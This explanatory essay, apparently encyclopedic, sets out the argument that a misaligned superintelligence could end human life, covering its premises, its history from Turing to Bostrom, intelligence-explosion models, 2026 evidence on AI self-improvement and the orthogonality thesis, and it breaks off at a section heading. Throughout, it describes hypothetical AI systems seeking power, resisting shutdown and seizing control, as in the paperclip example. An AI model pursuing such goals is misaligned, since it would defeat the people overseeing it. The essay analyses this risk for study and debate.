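# The argument that superintelligent AI could end human life because its goals differ from ours

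## The argument and its terms

Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than people could end human life. In the version most of them now defend, the system pursues a goal that doesn't include human survival, people or the things they live on are in its way, and it is capable enough to prevail. It need not hate people or malfunction. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and by 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking had all publicly voiced concern about such systems. No such system exists today, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could build one, what it would do and whether people could stop it.

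### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system would qualify if it outdid the best virologists at virology, the best diplomats at negotiation, and so on through most of what people do with their minds. Writers differ on how capable the system must be. Bostrom, in the early paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, required a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark gave a far more demanding example in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026): a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. The argument requires only a system superior enough to win a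 conflict with people who realize late, or never, that the conflict is coming.

"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this literature. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not include wisdom or kindness. A reader who takes the word to include those qualities will find parts of the argument false by definition.

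An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose one, as would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, object that both sides of the AI debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably, and they propose reserving "existential" for extinction. The wider definition is still useful because people might survive under the permanent control of machines. Disempowerment, meaning humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, can happen with or without extinction.

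A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For someone saving money to sail round the world, the voyage is a final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. Getting more computers would be an instrumental goal for it. Saying that a machine has a goal means that its choices reliably steer towards some outcome, as a chess program's moves steer towards checkmate, and implies nothing about feelings.

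Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its makers or users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), long before the word came into use. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, he wrote, the owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has not malfunctioned, but its program maximizes the number of bottles made rather than the profit the owner wanted.

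### The five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build a superintelligence, and may do so.
2. Intelligence does not by itself bring concern for people.
3. Training may fail to supply that concern.
4. Most final goals give a capable system reasons to gain power and to prevent people from stopping it.
5. Such a system could succeed, and people might not survive its success.

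The conclusion is that human extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence is a serious possibility. Someone can accept this conclusion and still expect things to turn out well.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument differently. They begin with the difficulty of specifying what we want, then add instrumental goals (such as self-preservation), rapid self-improvement to superhuman ability, resistance to correction, and finally a cognitive advantage so large that people could not regain control. Their version makes fast self-improvement a separate step. The first premise above would also hold if AI reached superintelligence slowly, though people would then have more time to notice trouble. Their version also has no separate step for the claim that intelligence does not bring kindness with it, an important omission because some critics dispute that claim. They quote Melanie Mitchell,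 a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who told an interviewer in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Anyone who agrees with her can accept that goals are hard to specify and still reject the conclusion.

The argument requires all five premises to be true of the same system. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, the other premises don't matter. If great intelligence brought concern for people, even clumsy training would do no lasting harm. Training that reliably instilled this concern would make up for intelligence not producing it. A system with a strange goal but no reason to seek power might just be useless. One that sought power but lacked the means to take it would be a security problem and might kill people, but others would survive to deal with it. A critic therefore needs to refute only one premise, but merely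 casting doubt on a premise lowers the estimated risk without eliminating it.

The premises are claims about what may or could happen, and several things can each be possible without being possible together. A tossed coin may land heads and may land tails, but it cannot do both. The argument therefore works only if each premise holds on the assumption that the earlier ones do. Assuming a company has built a superintelligence, a defender must show that training could have failed to give that system concern for people, and that, if it did fail, the same system's goals would favour seizing power. Supporting each premise with a different hypothetical system does not show that the premises could all be true of one.

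Claims of possibility also vary in strength. The weakest is that something is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. Bostrom notes that his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. A stronger claim is that something is a serious possibility, meaning that it is likely enough, on present knowledge, that sensible people would work to prevent it, as an engineer would if a bridge had a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling.

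A probability claim goes further and puts a number on the outcome. Rewrite each premise without its "may" or "could", so that the first becomes "people will build a superintelligence" and the last "it will succeed and people will die out". Let *p*₁ be the probability of the first, and let each later *p* be the probability of the next premise given all the earlier ones. The probability of extinction by this route is then

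*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Someone who gives every factor 0.9 arrives at about 59%, while someone who gives each 0.5 arrives at about 3%. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but they help explain how two people can agree that each step is quite possible and still reach very different overall probabilities.

Public statements often mix the two sorts of claim. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Tegmark told CBS News that the probability of people losing control, rather than dying, was "way above 50%" over a few decades if there is an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. The two figures measure different risks, and deriving either from the five premises requires further judgements about how likely each step is.

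### Three claims that people mistake for this one

The argument does not require a machine to become conscious or to hate its makers, though some listeners assume it does. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world intelligently according to its preferences, and they cite chess programs as a small existing example of unconscious goal-seeking. A machine also need not hate people to harm them. Bostrom argues that a system calculating pi might harm people because they could threaten its project and because they "certainly constitute physical resources".

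Misuse is a real but separate danger. Swoboda and colleagues describe misuse and accidents as different pathways to harm. They mention a 2022 case in which researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily be made to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. In misuse, the system does what a user with terrible aims wants, and it need not be superintelligent. The remedies also differ, because strict limits on who may use a system don't help if its makers have got its goals wrong. Solving the control problem (the problem of keeping a system more capable than its makers acting as they intend) could make misuse worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that companies that solved it would have created the most intense concentration of power in human history.

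AI could take people's jobs just by doing useful work cheaply and obediently. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) distinguished this from extinction. He expected that once machines could design better machines, people would no longer need to work at all, and he asked whether that would lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". On his account, the end of work comes before either outcome, and which one follows depends on whether people have given the machines the aim of serving human beings.

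### From Turing to Bostrom

The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would take control before most of the reasons for expecting this were developed. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) opens its account of machine takeover with a 1951 text in which Turing thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, an image he took from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In another 1951 passage, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but remarked that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species. These passages explain why machines might overtake us, but not why a machine would act against us or why the off switch might fail.

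Wiener worked on both gaps, reasoning from existing checkers programs that adjusted the weight they gave to different features of a position by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that the designer of a learning machine loses an effective understanding of how it reaches its decisions, and that because the machine works faster than people do, they may understand the danger only after the damage is done. He therefore argued that the purpose we put into the machine had better be "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine trained on war games whose scoring rules did not match what a country wanted. Such a machine might win on points while failing to preserve the country.

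Wiener expected the brain to keep some advantage over machines for a long time, and his warning did not assume a machine cleverer overall than its makers. It therefore covers more machines than the modern argument does, including quite modest ones, but it is weaker because a modest machine is unlikely to stop everyone who tries to switch it off.

Good added the idea of runaway growth. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and argued that it would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers rely heavily on that condition, but Good opens the paper by stating that the survival of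 man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

In January 2006, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reported that he could find no major works on the global dangers of AI to cite. In his chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to explain why people misjudge machine minds. He argued that humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in the other's place. That method fails on AI, he argued, because human minds make up only a tiny part of the enormous range of possible minds.

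Yudkowsky drew on an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many events at once, yet when they retold stories about God, they had him finish one task before starting the next. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors on every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The result is evidence about human imagination and not about how an AI would behave, but it gives a reason to distrust the feeling that a very clever machine would surely be decent. Yudkowsky worried most about a catastrophe in which researchers trust that feeling. They build an AI that works without knowing why, then believe, on no better grounds, that it will be friendly.

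In the same year, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the power-seeking premise its first full treatment. He argued that almost all advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent this (Omohundro, 2008).

Bostrom combined these ideas in 2012. The orthogonality thesis implies that we cannot count on a superintelligence to have good final goals. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share instrumental goals such as survival and acquiring resources. This means that even a harmless-sounding goal may lead to harmful behaviour. Bostrom wrote that it might be possible to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that it is no less possible, and "probably technically easier", to build one that values only calculating the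 decimals of pi. Such a system might cooperate with people for as long as that yielded more decimals, but its behaviour would change at once if destroying the human species would yield more. The "technically easier" remark is the part most open to question in light of later developments, because it fits a goal that a programmer writes down better than one that a system learns from vast amounts of human text.

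### Why public figures cited *Superintelligence*

Before 2014, anyone who wanted to recommend the argument had to send people to a philosophy article, a chapter in an edited volume and some conference papers, each of which covered part of it. *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, covered all of it in 352 pages: how people might build such a system, why it would be hard to control, how it might take over and what to do beforehand. The book was easier to cite than science fiction or an internet essay because it was written by an Oxford philosopher and published by a university press. It also had memorable images, such as the opening fable, in which some sparrows set out to find an owl chick to raise as their servant and put off the question of how to tame an owl until they have one.

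Famous readers did much to publicize the book. Musk endorsed its warning in August 2014, about a month before it went on sale in the United States, and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Later that month the book was number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books. Gates said in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" it. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

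Reviewers were less enthusiastic, though few were hostile. The *Financial Times* science editor found the language opaque in places but the case for early work on machine values convincing. Tom Chivers, in the *Daily Telegraph*, thought the book was hard to read but worth the effort. *The Economist* described much of it as "speculations built upon plausible conjecture" but still judged it valuable. Caspar Henderson, in the *Guardian*, noted that predictions of machines overtaking people had failed before, in the 1960s, but thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility. Henderson and *The Economist*, at least, accepted the argument as a claim about what could happen, without endorsing the view that it was likely.

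Bostrom left open whether human-level AI would arrive within years, later in the century or not for centuries. This may also help explain why *Superintelligence* spread so widely, since a public figure could recommend it without committing to a date.

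## Whether machines far more capable than people will be built

The case for the first premise begins with the brain, a physical organ that weighs about 1.5 kilograms and uses roughly as much power as a dim light bulb. Nobody has identified any work it does that a machine could never do. Philosophers who hold that machines will always lack consciousness or real understanding may be right, but to refute the premise they would have to name some cognitive work, such as designing a vaccine or running a negotiation, that no machine will ever be able to do.

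There is also no known reason why intelligence should peak at the human level. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on the food a forager could find, limits that don't apply to machines. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. A transistor does much less than a neuron each time, so this doesn't give machines a million-fold lead, but it suggests that brains are far from any physical limit on speed.

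Software has further advantages. Raising and training a surgeon takes about thirty years and produces one surgeon. A company that has trained one AI system can run as many copies as it has chips for, and faster chips make every copy faster. Numbers alone may not be enough, since a thousand average chess players working together would still lose to the world champion. But a system as good as the best human scientists that ran a hundred times faster would do a century of thinking in a year. Most of the difficulty in building machines far more capable than people therefore lies in reaching the human level.

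### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities can design better machines than they can. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his reasoning shows only that the machine could make some improvement. Later improvements might be smaller or come more slowly. Good also assumed that the machine had already been built, so his argument gives no reason to think that anyone will build it.

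The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close both gaps. In Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three steps:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

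Each step holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. One is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The other is that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second step depends on how people build the first AI. A detailed copy of a human brain might work without showing anyone how to make a better one. But the methods that produce most software can also improve it, and if AI comes from such a method, AI+ should follow.

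The third step repeats Good's reasoning but makes explicit his unstated assumption that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent can make a successor only 5% more intelligent than itself, and that successor can make one only 2.5% more intelligent, and so on, intelligence levels off a little above where it began.

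After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece published by the think tank IEET that Chalmers had refused to define any of his three terms. Chalmers's paper does define them, but its comparison with a mouse assumes that mice, people and machines all lie on one scale of intelligence. Today's AI systems fit badly on such a scale because they outdo experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

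Chalmers also considers how quickly this could happen. If the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would take only four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics forbid this, but argues that the process might continue until it reached physical limits, and that human brains are probably far from those limits.

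### A simple model of the explosion

A little algebra shows what the dispute is about. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, and hold the number of human researchers and the supply of chips fixed. Suppose that the pace of progress is

pace = *k* × *A*^φ,

where *k* is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly past progress affects the pace of new progress. A 1% rise in *A* raises the pace by φ%. If φ is greater than 1, the pace rises faster than the technology itself, so the percentage growth rate keeps climbing. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, each further doubling takes longer than the one before. In general, every doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the previous one.

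If φ = 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 months, the third 6 and the fourth 4.2. Ten doublings, which make the technology about a thousand times better, take just under 40 months. The infinitely many doublings after that would all fit into about the next six weeks. Since nothing real becomes infinite, some limit must break the pattern before then, but the model does not specify where.

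If φ is instead 0.5 and the first doubling again takes 12 months, the second takes 17 months, the third 24 and the fourth 34. After ten years the technology is about 26 times better, compared with 1,024 times if every doubling had taken a year. The machines keep improving themselves, but each improvement raises the difficulty of finding the next one by more than it raises their ability to find it. Progress therefore slows, but it would stop only if the technology reached a hard limit.

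The value of φ has to come from evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides φ into two parts. The first is the effect of existing knowledge on the search for more, with the amount of research effort held fixed. Economists have found this effect to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The second part is specific to AI. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more of the research on algorithms. Growth accelerates by itself only if the two parts add up to more than 1, so if the first is 0.3, the second must exceed 0.7.

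### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on assumptions about growth that nobody has properly supported.

One of his objections is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors reported in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The best reply is that better AI produces more AI researchers, whereas better chips did not produce more chip designers. Bloom's figure is therefore good evidence about the first part of φ but provides little evidence about the second.

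A second objection is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. If a tenth of the time in a research project goes on waiting for experiments to run, doing everything else instantly makes the project only ten times faster. AI research needs many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experimental work. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process and then stalls. For example, code that already runs at half the speed a chip allows can become at most twice as fast.

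Defenders can accept all of this and still point out that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Developers can also earn money from better AI and spend it on more chips for experiments, though building data centres takes longer than rewriting software.

Thorstad also doubts that accelerating growth could last long enough to produce the kind of explosion he criticizes, which would need many doublings in a row. Growth processes in a finite world usually slow down well before that. He adds that performance tends to rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains. This is a serious objection to a sudden explosion but a weaker one to the first premise, because steady gains were enough to take chess programs past every human player.

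Chalmers tried to show that small differences in intelligence can have large effects by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. The example may show that a modest gain in ability sometimes has a large effect, but it can't show that gains would continue to have large effects through dozens of generations. Thorstad has the stronger argument on that point.

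### What survives if progress is gradual

The first premise can still be true if φ is below 1, because AI can pass human ability as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips, as they have so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, those trends increase effective computing power twelve- to fifteenfold a year, and most of that growth came before AI did much AI research.

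Gradual progress does weaken other parts of the argument, because it would give people longer to notice trouble and rivals time to catch up with a leader. It also makes the first premise less certain. Spending can't grow several-fold a year forever, and if money or electricity ran short while φ was below 1, progress might slow before machines got far beyond people. Local opposition has already had some effect, with at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

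Uneven progress may be a bigger obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise that kind of work millions of times. No such check exists for good judgement in diplomacy. The feedback loop could therefore greatly speed up progress in programming and mathematics but not in other fields, producing a formidable machine that is not a superintelligence. Narrow progress might still lead to broader capabilities, for instance if such a machine discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

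### The evidence in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says the horizon was growing about tenfold a year by METR's 2026 update, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies were catching up on a newer form of training and could not keep raising their spending on it so quickly. The trend is limited as evidence because the tasks have clear right answers, which much human work lacks. A horizon of a week on such tasks would not mean that a model could replace an employee for a week.

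Companies also publish figures on how much AI research their AI does. In November 2026 OpenAI reported estimated success rates for tasks its researchers had delegated to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

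The jobs also varied widely around the average. Agents handled 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. Some of them described developing ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the company's coding assistant. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the new model "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had released a model at that level.

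Anthropic says that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged, though this figure measures how much code Claude writes better than how much it contributes to discovery. Staff from METR, an outside organization, worked inside the company from August to October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

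That is the strongest evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun to matter, but it is fragile. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Readers also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR took no payment, but Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the report came out shortly before Anthropic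 was due to sell shares to the public, when it hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion, and a company in that position gains if people believe its product is improving itself.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a second growth model, in which AI progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up. The useful test is whether growth would still accelerate if companies stopped adding people and chips.

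Cunningham and colleagues attempted that test in September 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that a given percentage rise in research effort yields an equal percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency, because both have been growing about threefold a year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% a point.

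They then estimated the actual figure. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's released models gained 16 points. At the start of that period AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and by the end Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point. Even at that rate, which relies on a fourfold claim they think is probably exaggerated, the loop was too weak to sustain itself. They also think the gain per point has probably been rising, and say that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

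Newer reports complicate this result. In METR's polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. By the arithmetic above, such a doubling would pass the 15% mark if the two models were less than about five points apart. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR had concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and such answers are hard to calibrate. Staff time is only one input to research, so research output rises by less than the gain employees perceive. The claim that the loop is still too weak looks less secure than it did in September, but nobody has shown that the loop is strong enough.

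Experiments in which a system directly improves itself have produced modest results. Wen (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found systems that could keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making them, but no reliable acceleration. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a mid-sized model edited the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Its best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started again from the original model, so the gains did not build on one another, as they would have to in an intelligence explosion.

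### How soon

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither milestone is superintelligence, but superintelligence would soon follow if an intelligence explosion occurred. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027.

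Other forecasters have been more cautious. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. Anthropic's near-doubling a year later is more than a forecaster who expected no acceleration would have predicted, but it doesn't prove these forecasters wrong, because it concerns one company and a different measure.

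Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the extrapolation. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan in it. If he is right, the trends above track an approach that cannot reach human-level intelligence, and the forecasts of an early arrival are badly wrong. His view does not contradict the first premise, since he expects machines of a different design to surpass people eventually.

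## Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

As Bostrom pointed out in 2003, a superintelligence should be better than any philosopher at ethics, at least where reasoning can find the answers. But a machine could know what is right without being disposed to do it. The second premise, that intelligence does not by itself bring concern for people, rests on this possibility.

### The orthogonality thesis

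The usual support for the premise is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph. According to the thesis, nearly every point on a graph of intelligence against goals describes a mind that could exist.

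The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a brilliant system with a goal that people would find pointless or horrible.

Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. Software that finds a driver the quickest route to a hospital can also find the quickest route to a bank he plans to rob. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* uses the word "efficiency" instead, because "intelligence" has too many other associations. Bostrom chose the narrow meaning because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system that plans well can change the world even if its goals make no sense to anyone else.

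Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is the only ability the thesis concerns.

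The thesis draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining makes a person take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about what is good for people and still not help them, unless it already had some goal that helping them would serve.

Philosophers still disagree about Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but Bostrom says his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, do motivate by themselves. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might also work so differently from us that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires, and then a theory about how beliefs motivate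 would not apply to it. These replies are enough to defend a claim about what is possible, but they don't show how likely it is.

### The paperclip maximizer

The thesis's best-known illustration dates from 2003, before the thesis had a name, when Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. At first such a system might buy wire and keep the machines running, as any good factory manager would. But no number of paperclips is enough to meet its goal, so it never has a reason to stop. When the wire runs out, it could use the metal in cars and bridges, and then the planet's other materials, including people. In Bostrom's version, the system turns first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

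The paperclip story shows that a goal can sound harmless and still be deadly, even when no one is malicious. The danger arises because the system is told to make as many paperclips as possible and has no other goal that would make it spare people. A human manager given the same instruction would understand its many unstated limits, because she cares about things besides paperclips.

The story does not show that anyone would build such a system. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the goal serves as an illustration partly because nobody is likely to implement it, and because it carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Bostrom suggested that such a system might come about if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing its goals, but he did not estimate how likely such a mistake was.

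The goal of making paperclips is also hard to specify. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen asks whether staples would count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use. If a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, a world with no paper and nobody to clip it contains no paperclips, and the machine becomes much less threatening. The machine is therefore deadly only if its goal is precise enough to guide a superintelligence but leaves out what people wanted paperclips for.

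*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses such scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in living things to serve survival, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. That is a good reason to expect an evolved intelligence to have some values, but they need not include concern for others. A leopard's intelligence, for example, evolved to serve needs that do not include the welfare of antelopes.

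### Possible, easy or likely

People use "orthogonality thesis" to mean at least three claims. The first is that superintelligences with terrible goals are possible. The second is that they are as easy to build as superintelligences with any other goals, so we could infer nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence. The third is that people are likely to build one with terrible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that supporters defend the first claim and then draw conclusions that need one of the others.

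The post's author polled readers on what the thesis implies. Fourteen of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and a reader's comment may have swayed the second poll, but the results suggest that the thesis's name misleads people. "Orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated", but things that can occur in any combination may still be strongly correlated. People of any height can be light or heavy, for example, yet a doctor who knows a patient's height can make a fair guess at the weight.

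The orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated, does not by itself show that a superintelligence is likely to end human life. Only a tiny share of conceivable goals leaves room for human beings, so a superintelligence with a randomly drawn goal would almost certainly be fatal. But developers do not draw goals at random. Almost no arrangement of steel, glass and rubber is a working car, yet factories routinely produce working cars because their engineers are trying to make them. Whether AI developers can produce the goals they intend as reliably depends on training, which the thesis does not cover.

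There are also reasons to expect some correlation between intelligence and good goals. The post suggests that the vast majority of developers want systems that are safe for people, and that a machine might be unable to model social behaviour without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. The second suggestion is unproven, but it is compatible with everything Bostrom says about logical possibility.

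The argument for extinction requires slightly more than the logical possibility of superintelligences with terrible goals. Even if they are possible, as the orthogonality thesis holds, people would be safe if every workable method of building a superintelligence happened to make it kind. A defender of the argument must therefore hold that some method developers might really use could produce a superintelligence with no concern for people. She need not hold that all goals are equally easy to build in, and Bostrom himself expects simple goals to be easier than humanlike ones. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the related claim that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014).

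To show that extinction is a serious possibility, a defender must also use the third premise to show that developers might well use such a method and fail to notice or correct the result. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states the orthogonality thesis as the modest claim that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals, and treats the difficulty of giving a system the right goals as a separate assumption. He does not try to defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and he says it is unclear whether giving systems the right goals will be hard.

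### Would it not see that the goal is foolish?

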